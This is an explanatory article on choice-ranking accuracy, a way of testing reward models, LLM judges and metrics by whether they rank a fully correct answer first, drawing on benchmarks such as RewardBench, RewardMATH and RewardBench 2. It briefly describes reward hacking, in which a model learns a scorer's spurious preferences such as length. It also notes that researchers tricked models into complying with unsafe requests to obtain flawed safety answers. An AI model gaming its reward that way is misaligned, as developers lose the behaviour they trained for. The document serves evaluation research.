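# Choice-ranking accuracy: testing evaluation metrics by whether they pick the fully correct answer

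## How the test works

Choice-ranking accuracy measures how often an automatic scorer gives its highest mark to a fully correct answer. A scorer is any automatic method that assigns a number or a rank to an answer. To test one, a researcher collects several answers to the same question, at least one of them fully correct and the rest flawed, and checks which one scores highest. An answer is fully correct only if its final result and every step of its reasoning are right by the test's stated standard. The measure comes from machine learning and is mostly used with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write long solutions faster than people can check them.

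### Why scorers need testing

A maths problem with a known answer needs no scorer, because a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the key. Most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, concludes that training only on checkable answers fails for the great majority of real-world tasks.

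Developers use scorers to compare models and to choose which of several sampled answers a user sees. Scorers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out answers and the training software makes high-scoring ones more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a less visible use, filtering data.

Scoring mistakes do more harm in some of these uses than in others. A mistake in grading puts a wrong number in a table, while a mistake in selection gives the user a wrong answer when a right one was among the samples. In training, the harm can compound because the model adapts to the scorer. If long answers score well, for example, the model learns to write long answers. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes this as reward hacking, in which the model learns the scorer's spurious preferences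 instead of the behaviour its developers wanted.

It is less clear how much error training can tolerate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. But the paper warns about rewards built from rubrics, where a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria and software combines the verdicts into one number. With these rewards, training depends heavily on the quality of the checker.

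### The kinds of scorer

Most current scorers are language models. Developers make a reward model by retraining a language model to output a number for an answer's quality, usually on pairs of answers with the better one marked. A process reward model scores each reasoning step instead of only the whole answer. An LLM (large language model) judge is an ordinary model prompted to rate an answer or compare several, with no retraining. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, place generative verifiers between process reward models and LLM judges because they write an assessment and then turn it into a score.

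Simpler methods are still in use. Similarity metrics such as BLEU, long a standard in machine translation, count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. For reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier also list rule-based matching against a known chain of steps, and uncertainty measures, which use a model's confidence in its own words as a sign of quality. Cross-encoders process two sentences together and estimate whether one follows from the other.

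All of these take in text and output a number, so a single test can compare them, but researchers have been slow to take advantage of this. Gehrmann's citation analysis found that work on reward models, evaluation metrics and LLM judges forms largely separate literatures that use different words for the same methods. Gehrmann then ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric, on a benchmark meant for reward models. On hard English-to-Chinese examples, it identified the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. From Chinese to English, CometKiwi did worse, scoring 59% to GPT-4o's 77%.

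### Evaluating the evaluator

Testing a scorer is a form of meta-evaluation, which means evaluating an evaluation method. Gehrmann credits Callison-Burch and colleagues with popularising the practice in language technology in 2007, through yearly contests among machine translation metrics.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a general setup in which a metric and people score the same batch of outputs, and a "meta-metric" takes both lists of scores and returns one number for how good the metric is. Choice-ranking accuracy follows this setup, except that each output has a label, correct or flawed, instead of a human score, and the meta-metric uses only which candidate the metric ranked first.

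The procedure runs as follows.

1. The tester picks a question whose answers can be right or wrong.
2. The tester assembles a candidate set, the answers that the scorer must rank. At least one is fully correct. Each of the others has a wrong result, a wrong step or a missing requirement.
3. The tester labels every candidate and hides the labels from the scorer.
4. The scorer takes in the question with each candidate and returns a score.
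5. The candidate with the highest score becomes the scorer's choice.
6. The tester looks up that candidate's label, records 1 for correct and 0 for flawed, and averages the record over all the questions.

### An example with four candidates

Here is a primary-school maths problem. A baker bakes 2 trays of rolls, with 2 dozen on each. She sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?

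The table gives four candidate answers, their hidden labels, and the marks from two invented scorers, P and Q.

| Candidate | Hidden label | Scorer P | Scorer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. 2 × 2 = 4 dozen, which is 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 3. She fills 3 bags. | Fully correct | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| B. 2 × 2 = 4 dozen, which is 42 rolls. 42 − 30 = 12. 12 ÷ 6 = 2. She fills 2 bags. | Flawed: wrong result | 0.20 | 0.15 |
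| C. 2 trays plus 2 dozen makes 4 dozen, which is 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 3. She fills 3 bags. | Flawed: right result, wrong step | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| D. 2 × 2 = 4 dozen, which is 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18 rolls are left. | Flawed: incomplete | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Candidate C adds the number of trays to the number of dozens in each, which makes no sense. The sum is right only because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2. With three trays, the same method would give 5 dozen instead of 6.

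Scorer P ranks A first and earns a 1. Scorer Q ranks C first and earns a 0. The test gives Q no credit for rating the correct answer at 0.84, ranking the wrong result last, or putting two of the three correct-flawed pairs in the right order. It also ignores the size of the scores, so both choices would stay the same if Q multiplied all its scores by ten or P halved the gap between A and D.

Whether Q passes also depends on the labels. A tester who looked only at final results would have marked C correct, and Q would have passed.

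One question proves little, so the tester repeats the exercise. Suppose that over 200 such questions, P picks the fully correct answer 150 times and Q picks it 90 times, giving them choice-ranking accuracies of 75% and 45%. Choosing at random would score 25% on average, because one of the four answers in each set is correct.

### What the test offers over a correlation with human ratings

The more traditional way to validate a scorer is to have people rate a set of answers and then compute how closely the scorer's scores follow their ratings. Human ratings are an unreliable standard for this. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RewardBench* that accuracy on older test sets built from human preferences tops out between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another, so even a perfect scorer could not get full marks. People have much less room to disagree about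 whether 48 − 30 is 18, and Malik and colleagues chose correctness labels over preferences for a similar reason.

Overall preferences also combine everything the raters cared about into one judgment. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts' preferences between long research answers with automatic scores for particular qualities. Preferences and relevance scores agreed at most 35.2% of the time, even on cases where the experts agreed with each other. The paper concludes that preference rankings are suitable for comparing whole systems but work poorly for single answers. Correctness labels also have a limitation, since they exist only for questions where somebody can determine what is correct.

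Correlation also requires a consistent scale across questions. One rater may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and a scorer that scores too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones can gain or lose correlation for reasons unrelated to how well it judges individual answers. The choice test compares scores only within a question, so the raters and the scorer don't need to keep the same scale from one question to the next.

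The best argument for the test is that it measures the task the scorer will be used for. Someone selecting an answer needs the scorer to identify the best candidate for a given question, and a good correlation over a whole dataset does not establish that it can. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) reports on a GPT-5 judge that rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time. Its choices captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice.

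The explanation is simple once each score is split into two parts, the average for the prompt and the candidate's distance from that average. Some prompts draw poor answers from every model and others draw good ones. Judge and reference largely agreed about which prompts those were, and such differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Selection can use none of this, since all the candidates share a prompt. On the remaining part, the differences among answers to one prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. (The references in this experiment were graded quality scores, so 31.6% is a close cousin of choice-ranking accuracy and a little different from the strict version.)

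Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, makes the same point with a constructed case from robotics, where the candidates are control policies and the questions are tasks. Two evaluators both correlate at .954 with the real success rates, but one picks the best policy on two tasks out of three and the other on none. Viola also proves that, in the worst case, a correlation of .9 guarantees nothing about the quality of the choices when there are fifteen or more candidates. This result reveals little about typical scorers, but it shows that a high correlation alone doesn't justify using a scorer to choose between candidates.

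Some researchers now use the choice test to check their own correlations. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) first correlated several properties of written-out reasoning with correctness, including its length and the fraction of failed steps. It then ranked 64 candidate solutions per question by each property and checked whether the top one was correct. Ranking by the fraction of failed steps most often put a correct solution first.

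### History and names

The test grew out of a method for getting better answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each problem, had a trained "verifier" estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the top one. This improved results about as much as using a model thirty times larger. They labelled the training solutions by final answer alone, and noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, as candidate C does. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues turned the choice into a standard benchmark for reward models, RewardBench. It pairs one good answer with one bad one, and the model passes if it scores the good one higher, which random guessing would achieve half the time. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) objected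 that a single comparison is too little evidence, and built RewardMATH, which has nine flawed solutions against one correct. *AceMath* (2024) contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's maths pairs with around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with one correct answer against three flawed ones in most of its subject areas, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. RewardBench 2 remains in use, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

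The measure has several names. *Diffusion Reward Models* uses the term "best-of-4" for its format, and other work refers to best-of-k or best-of-N accuracy. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) uses "Top1 accuracy", shortened to Acc@1. Landesberg uses "top-1 accuracy" and notes that statisticians who study ranking and selection call it the probability of correct selection. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* calls the design a "one-to-many comparison". With only two candidates, the measure reduces to pairwise accuracy, the share of correct-flawed pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) uses a graded version of pairwise accuracy, counting the pairs in which the more correct answer scores higher.

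The name "Best-of-N selection" can cause confusion because it also refers to a way of producing answers. As *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) defines it, a model generates N responses independently, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the final answer. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this "Best-of-k". Sometimes none of the N responses is correct. If a model produces at least one correct answer on only 40% of problems, even a perfect scorer can deliver a correct answer on only 40% of them. The same scorer would get 100% on a choice-ranking test, because every candidate set includes a correct answer.

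## Where the correct and flawed candidates come from

The way a tester builds the candidate set affects how hard the test is and what a good score means. If the flawed answers differ from the correct one in some way besides the flaw, a scorer can pick the correct one without detecting the flaw.

A flawed answer can come from a model that made a mistake without being told to, a model that was told to make one, or a program that introduced an error into a correct answer.

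### Natural errors

The simplest method is to ask language models the same question many times and sort their answers into right and wrong. Frick, Li and colleagues did this in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* for 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, a total of 81,760 answers from four models. The 32 samples for a prompt may not include a correct answer, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compares each reward model's picks with what perfect selection from the same samples would have achieved.

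The best reason to prefer natural errors is that they are the kind that occur when a scorer is used. They can be hard to collect, because a strong model gets easy questions right nearly every time, leaving no flawed answers to use. Malik and colleagues found that most recent models already responded properly to unsafe requests, so for the safety part of RewardBench 2 they had to add models with weak safeguards and trick others into complying. The shortage also affects which questions are kept. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) built sets of three correct and three flawed answers for coding and safety, and dropped every problem for which their models had not produced all six. A rule like this removes questions that are very easy or very hard for the models in the pool.

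With natural sampling, authorship can also be a clue to correctness, because weaker models supply more of the flawed answers. In the 2025 safety sets, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 11.6% of the correct answers and only 1.3% of the flawed ones. About nine in ten of its answers were correct, so a scorer could have gained accuracy just by favoring Claude's style.

Malik and colleagues ran reward models on answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models ranked the output of the model they were built from a little higher than other reward models did. This bias may have little effect in practice. When the same researchers built factual questions with either all four candidates from one model or candidates from a mixed pool, they saw no clear difference in difficulty, and scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85.

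### Errors on request

When ordinary answers don't contain enough mistakes, a tester can instruct a model to make some. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected both ordinary answers and answers from a model told to make subtle factual errors. They put this instruction in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. Some of the resulting errors are obvious. For example, one answer about the differences between Test and one-day cricket includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

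The team then compared versions of the test with natural errors only, requested errors only, and a mixture. Reward models scored lowest on the version with only natural errors. Natural errors alone would have left too few questions, so the published set combines both kinds, with slightly more than half the material coming from requested errors. Its scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be with natural errors alone.

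Asking for an error can also change other features of the answer, such as its length. Kim and colleagues reproduced the method of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4o writes correct and incorrect solutions in concise, detailed and formatted versions. The correct solutions got much shorter when the prompt called for concision, but the incorrect ones hardly did. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a concise solution to a simple problem is usually correct, while a deliberately wrong one takes more words.

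Another way to make a flawed candidate is to get a good answer to a slightly different question. In the Focus section of RewardBench 2, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, and the flawed candidates respond to the rewritten version. For example, one user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the flawed candidates discuss its effects on post-war diplomacy, the environment and American public opinion. These answers may contain no false statements. Because the labels depend on how the candidates were generated, the team checked the procedure by hand rather than every item. Off-topic answers seem easy to catch. The reward model with the best overall score on the benchmark got 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on following precise instructions.

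### Errors made by a program

Before language models could produce mistakes on request, researchers made them with simple editing programs. The correct solution to the baker's problem subtracts 30 rolls from 48 and puts the remaining 18 into 3 bags. A program could negate one of these steps ("48 − 30 is not 18"), repeat a step word for word, swap two steps, or insert a claim that the question doesn't support.

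Golovneva and colleagues used edits like these in 2022 to test ROSCOE, a suite of metrics for step-by-step reasoning. They started from Entailment Bank, a collection of human-written chains that derive a conclusion from stated facts. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) made a harder version by editing the intermediate conclusions, and added two subtler faults: a paraphrase of an earlier step and an irrelevant sentence. Each damaged chain contains exactly one error.

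Making a flawed candidate by editing an error into a correct chain takes little work and gives the tester unusual control. The tester knows which chain is flawed, what type of error it contains and where the error is, without having to label it separately. A metric can learn little from length or authorship about which chain is correct, since the flawed chain is nearly a copy of the correct one.

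The doubt is whether catching planted errors has much to do with catching real ones. Prasad and colleagues tested their metrics on both, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the scores separate flawed chains perfectly from sound ones and 0 when they are unrelated to the flaw. The results were:

| Type of error | Planted in Entailment Bank | In model-written maths solutions | In model-written answers about a passage |
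|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim (hallucination) | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Redundant information | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Repetition | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The metrics were very good at finding planted hallucinations but poor at finding the ones that human annotators had marked in real solutions. For repetition, they did better on the real errors than on the planted ones. Differences in the material must explain some of the gap, since the three columns use different kinds of question and a real chain can contain several errors at once. Even so, the score of 0.89 on planted hallucinations would have poorly predicted the 0.28 on real ones.

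Program edits also don't always make a solution wrong. Swapping two steps ruins the baker's solution, because each step uses the result of the one before, but many solutions contain steps that can go in either order. A repeated step is still true. The tester has to decide whether a clumsy but valid solution counts as "fully correct", and a metric that scores such solutions by a different standard may get a lower accuracy.

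The approach is still in use for AI agents, whose work is harder to mark than a maths solution. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) took correct records of agents using software tools, rearranged them into several valid sequences, and inserted unnecessary tool calls and unsupported thoughts. They asked judges to label steps instead of choosing between whole records. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched 89.6% of the labels for unsupported thoughts but only 55.7% of those for unnecessary steps. Both figures include unaltered steps, so a judge that rarely flags anything still gets some labels right.

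A program can also make edits that should not matter, such as typos and paraphrases. *reWordBench* applied these kinds of edits to existing test sets, and some leading reward models fell well below random accuracy. A test with only one wording of each candidate may therefore overstate how well a scorer recognises correct answers in general.

### How RewardBench gave the answer away

Taking correct and flawed answers from different sources can cause trouble, as in the maths part of the original RewardBench. Its correct solutions are the human-written ones from the MATH dataset, a collection of high-school problems, while its flawed solutions come from a version of GPT-4 that was not trained on human feedback.

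People who write out maths solutions tend to skip steps and do sums in their heads. Kim and colleagues found that the human solutions in RewardBench averaged 218.9 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 407.1 for the machine-written ones. The shorter solution was usually the correct one, so a scorer that favours short solutions could do well on the benchmark without checking the maths.

Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH in response. For each problem, it has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones, and all ten are machine-written. According to *AceMath*, RewardBench uses the human solution unchanged as its correct answer, while RewardMATH uses a GPT-4 rewrite of it. The problems come from MATH500, a standard selection from the MATH dataset. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which uses the benchmark, reports that the solutions came from 14 open and closed models.

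The new design changed the rankings. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small reward model, had been near the top of RewardBench. On RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. Internlm2-7b-reward ranked first on RewardMATH. Most LLM judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, largely because they gave every candidate the same mark.

In a later experiment, in 2025, the researchers kept RewardBench's flawed solutions but replaced the human-written correct ones with GPT-4o rewrites. Oasst-rm's accuracy fell sharply even though the maths was the same, so it had apparently been rewarding the look of the human solutions, most likely their length.

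Having nine flawed answers in each RewardMATH set gives a scorer more chances to fail, but this can explain only part of the drop that *AceMath* reports, from above 95% to around 30% or lower for most reward models. If a scorer prefers the correct solution in 95% of pairs, each flawed solution beats the correct one in 5% of sets. At least one of the nine then does so in at most 45% of sets, so the scorer still passes at least 55% of the time. For scores to fall to 30%, the individual comparisons must also be harder.

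In RewardMATH, the correct answer is always a GPT-4 rewrite, while the wrong answers come from a mixture of models, so a scorer could in principle pick the correct answer by detecting GPT-4's style.

### How RewardBench 2 certifies its labels

RewardMATH could rely on an answer key. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to test scorers on the kinds of requests people make of chatbots, most of which have no key, so it uses a different procedure for obtaining correct and flawed candidates in each of its six domains.

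The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, selected from about 3,000. Roughly 70% are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier test sets, mostly from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. The team compared the prompts with twenty widely used benchmarks and found no overlap. Twenty models and some human authors wrote the answers.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the flawed answers | Certification of the labels |
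|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural and requested errors | Two LLMs must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Natural answers that break a stated constraint | A program checks the constraint, and people check that meeting it did not spoil the answer |
| Maths | 183 | Natural errors | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Natural and requested | GPT-4o applies written criteria, then a manual check of every item |
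| Focus | 495 | Answers to an altered question | Manual check of the procedure only |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the team with help from AI | Manual check |

Every domain except Ties sets one correct answer against three flawed ones. Ties uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several right answers and any number of wrong ones. It tests whether a scorer ranks all the right answers above the wrong ones without favouring some right answers over others.

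The labels for precise instructions are the most reliable, because a short program can check a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. But an answer may obey the constraint and be poor in every other respect, which makes it unclear which candidate should win. The team took all four candidates from the same model to keep their general quality similar, and discarded the most extreme constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

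In maths, a pool of eight models gave five answers each, and the most common result became the provisional key. A small language model then compared every answer with that key. Both stages are fallible. The majority can be wrong, and two correct answers can look different because of rounding or units. The team therefore read every example in the domain. (A check on the result does not settle whether the reasoning behind it is sound.)

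Correctness is least well verified for the factuality answers. GPT-4o first sorted them into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked the rest. The procedure therefore tests scorers against labels that two other models agreed on, and a scorer that detected an error both had missed would lose a point.

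Agreement filters also tend to remove hard material. *AceMath*, for example, describes training data limited to problems on which two models reached the same final answer. About 800,000 of 2.3 million solutions passed. Some of the rejected solutions were surely wrong, but others must have been correct solutions to problems the weaker model could not solve. A test set filtered in a similar way will probably make scorers look better than they would on the questions people most need help with.

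### What wrong labels do to the score

No certification is perfect, and label errors lower the accuracy that even an ideal scorer can reach. The size of the drop depends on which label is wrong.

Suppose first that the answer marked correct is really flawed, and so are all the others. An ideal scorer has nothing right to choose. If it picks at random among k candidates, it still hits the marked one once in k times. With a share e of such sets, the highest attainable accuracy is

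1 − e + e/k.

If one set in five has this fault, the ceiling is 90% with two candidates, 85% with four and 82% with ten. If the labels are instead swapped, so that the only correct answer is marked as flawed, the ideal scorer is marked wrong on every such set and the ceiling is 1 − e, or 80%.

The other possibility is that an answer marked flawed is correct, perhaps because it gives a fraction where the key has a decimal. The set then holds two right answers and the test rewards only one of them. Suppose each of m flawed candidates has an independent probability f of really being correct, and the ideal scorer chooses at random among the right answers. Its expected accuracy is

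(1 − (1 − f)^(m+1)) / ((m + 1) f).

At f = 2%, that gives 99% with one flawed candidate, 97% with three and 91% with nine. An error rate that hardly matters in a pairwise test can lower accuracy by nine points in a test like RewardMATH, so larger candidate sets need cleaner labels.

Published error rates are rough. Kim and colleagues report that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind RewardBench's maths pairs, are incorrect, but they attribute the figure only to "recent findings". PRM800K consists of 800,000 human verdicts on individual steps, and a wrong verdict on one step doesn't necessarily make the label of the whole solution wrong.

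The scores suggest that the 20% figure does not carry over directly. If a fifth of the pairs had a wrong label, a scorer that followed the truth could reach 90% at most, but reward models have exceeded 95%. Most labels on whole solutions may be right, since the solutions labeled correct are reference solutions. The scorers may also have relied on length, which reliably predicts the label even when the label is wrong. A high score doesn't distinguish these explanations, and both could be true.

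### How many flawed candidates, and how close

The most systematic evidence on set design comes from the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, who ran 14 reward models through 16 versions of a maths test. They compared the results with a measurement that takes much more compute. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem, picked the one each reward model scored highest, and measured how far the reward model's scores drifted from the true accuracy of these picks as the number of samples grew. A good test design should predict this drift with little compute. The table covers nine of the designs and one of the two models that supplied the samples. It gives r², the share of the variation in drift that the test scores account for.

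| Correct candidates | Flawed candidates | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One human-written | One from GPT-4 without feedback training | 0.03 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One from GPT-4 without feedback training | 0.18 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One from Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.68 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | Three style variations from GPT-4o | 0.21 |
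| One GPT-4o rewrite | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The source of the candidates matters more than their number. A single flawed answer from a random model does far better than three restyled versions of GPT-4o's work, which are too alike to add much. Increasing the random flawed answers from one to three helps, but increasing them from three to nine adds only 0.02, which could easily be noise with just 14 reward models. The last two rows are also somewhat reassuring about RewardMATH, since varying who wrote the correct answers as well made almost no difference.

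According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), collecting more answers per question is a better use of a fixed budget than collecting more questions. But each extra answer needs a label, which may be wrong, so there is a limit to how many are worth adding. Three flawed answers per question seem a sensible default when people have to check them, and nine or more when a program can check them reliably.

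A test set may need more flawed candidates per question if the scorer will be used to choose among many answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* points out that as the number of samples grows, so does the chance that one of them exploits a weakness in the reward model. A scorer that chooses among 64 answers has to rank a correct one above the most misleading of them, and a set with three flawed candidates will seldom contain one that misleading.

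The flawed answers should resemble the correct one in everything except correctness. Similar wording alone does not make a test hard. A negated step differs from the original by a single word, yet the metrics of Prasad and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.88 on planted negations. Natural errors are often harder to detect because they come from a model's attempt at a correct solution, so the text around the mistake is as fluent and confident as in a correct one.

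Candidates can also be so close that people dispute which is better. Malik and colleagues excluded several categories from their safety domain, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human, because developers still disagree about the proper response. Excluding them keeps the labels defensible, but the test doesn't measure how a scorer handles such requests.

Flawed candidates also go out of date. The models that generated candidates for RewardBench 2 include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and a scorer that catches their mistakes may miss those of a stronger model. Testers can keep the questions and collect new wrong answers from stronger models, but these models make fewer mistakes, and their mistakes take more work to confirm.

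## Turning a scorer's output into a choice

Once the tester has a labelled candidate set, the scorer has to choose one candidate from it. Many scorers instead output a number for each answer, a number for each step, or a verdict on two answers at a time, so the tester needs a rule for turning that output into a choice. The same model can get quite different accuracies under different rules.

The basic rule is the one from the baker example: score each candidate alone and take the highest. Malik and colleagues write it as

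choice = argmax_j r_j,

where r_j is the score of candidate j. The rule suits ordinary reward models well. The model processes one answer at a time, so the order of the candidates can't affect the scores. The scores also have many decimal places, so two different answers rarely tie.

### Combining step scores

With a process reward model, the tester first has to reduce the step scores to one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three ways to do this: the minimum step score, the score of the last step, and the average. A fourth common choice is the product of all the step scores.

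Candidates A and C from the baker's problem differ only in C's faulty first step. Suppose a process reward model scores both, with step scores invented for this example.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fully correct) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| C (wrong first step) | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

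Ranking the answers by the minimum, product or average of their step scores selects A, while ranking them by the last step's score selects C. The model gave the bad step a low score, but it still gets the question wrong under the last-step rule.

The product has a different weakness. It penalises longer answers. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 multiply to 0.61, so the shorter answer is chosen even though the model's confidence was lower for every step in it. The geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product for an answer with k steps, removes this penalty. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for models that reason about images and found the geometric mean best or close to best throughout.

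Using only the last step's score can be reasonable, depending on how the model learned to score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training label. Human annotators or an LLM judge can mark whether each step is correct. In Monte Carlo estimation, software instead takes the solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and labels the step by whether the finished solutions reach the right answer. A model trained on Monte Carlo labels learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, so its score at the last step already takes all the earlier steps into account. Multiplying the scores would count one early mistake again at every later step.

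The evidence for this is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained two models from the same base, one with Monte Carlo labels and one with human labels, and used each to pick the best of eight sampled solutions on seven benchmarks. With Monte Carlo labels, the last step gave an average accuracy of 65.4%, against 64.9% for the minimum and 64.3% for the product. With human labels, the minimum was best at 65.6% and the last step was worst at 64.7%. Two other papers had similar results. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found the last step best for a model with Monte Carlo labels, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that it worked poorly with human labels and much better with automatic ones. But Zhang and colleagues also tested three publicly released models with Monte Carlo labels, and the last step was not the best rule for any of them. The last step also lost its advantage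 for their own Monte Carlo model when a stronger model wrote the solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found average differences of one point or less between the last step and the product.

A point or two is still enough to change which model looks better. These are two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on solutions from the stronger generator:

| Process reward model | Product | Minimum | Last step |
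|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 69.4% | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 67.7% | 69.5% | 67.9% |

RLHFlow wins by 1.7 points under the product and loses by 2.0 under the minimum. (A perfect scorer would have reached 77.5% on these samples.)

Some comparisons use different rules for different models. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes the product for three process reward models and the minimum for three others, following the papers that introduced those other three. This is reasonable, because a product makes little sense when scores can be negative, as two bad steps would multiply to a positive score. But the comparison is then between pairs of model and rule, so a reader can't tell how much of a gap comes from the model.

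### Rating, comparing and picking

LLM judges give the tester even more freedom, because the tester can put almost any request in the prompt. The judge can rate each answer alone, compare answers two at a time, or pick the best from the full list.

The number of judge calls varies widely by method. With ten candidates, rating each one takes ten calls and picking from a list takes one. Comparing every pair tak 45 calls, or 90 if the tester runs each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only nine, but one mistake can eliminate the correct answer. If a judge gets 90% of pairs right and its mistakes are independent, the only correct answer among eight will survive all three rounds 73% of the time. Comparing every pair avoids elimination by a single mistake, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and then the tester needs another rule to choose between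 them.

A judge comparing two solutions can use the point where they diverge to help locate an error, while a judge rating a single answer has to find the error unaided. Some judges seem better able to use this extra information than others. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested several judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o put 80.5% of pairs in the right order when it rated each answer alone, 85.6% when it compared two, and 86.8% when it ranked a whole list. But Prometheus 2 7B, a small model built for judging, scored 73.5% when rating and 43.0% when comparing, which is worse than guessing.

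Zhang and colleagues found a similar split between two larger judges choosing among eight maths solutions. Each judge was tested with two procedures. It either marked every step and chose the solution with the highest share of correct steps, or ran a knockout between the solutions. On solutions from the stronger generator, switching from step marking to the knockout raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% and lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from 69.0% to 67.7%, which widened the gap between them from 0.1 to 2.6 points.

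### Order effects

When a judge reads more than one answer in the same prompt, their order can affect its verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with ties not allowed. The share of pairs on which a judge chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of those pairs were presumably so close in quality that a slight position bias could decide the verdict. A correct and a flawed maths solution should usually be easier to tell apart.

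Longer lists make the problem worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from up to 160 options increasingly favoured the early ones. The preference remained when the numbering was reversed so that the first option had the highest number, so the models were responding to position rather than to the label "1". *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) had a model rank films from the MovieLens dataset in different orders. The consistency of its rankings fell from 0.67 with 10 films to 0.47 with 30. When the model selected one film at a time, consistency fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. This suggests asking a judge for the single best answer, which is all the choice test needs, instead of a full ranking, although recommending films is very different from judging maths solutions.

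Listing the candidates in a fixed order can distort a judge's score. Suppose a judge recognises the correct answer on half the questions and picks the first candidate on the rest. It scores 100% if the tester always lists the correct answer first, but only 50% if the correct answer always comes last. Shuffling the four candidates gives 62.5% on average, which is the accuracy to expect from this judge when answers come in no particular order.

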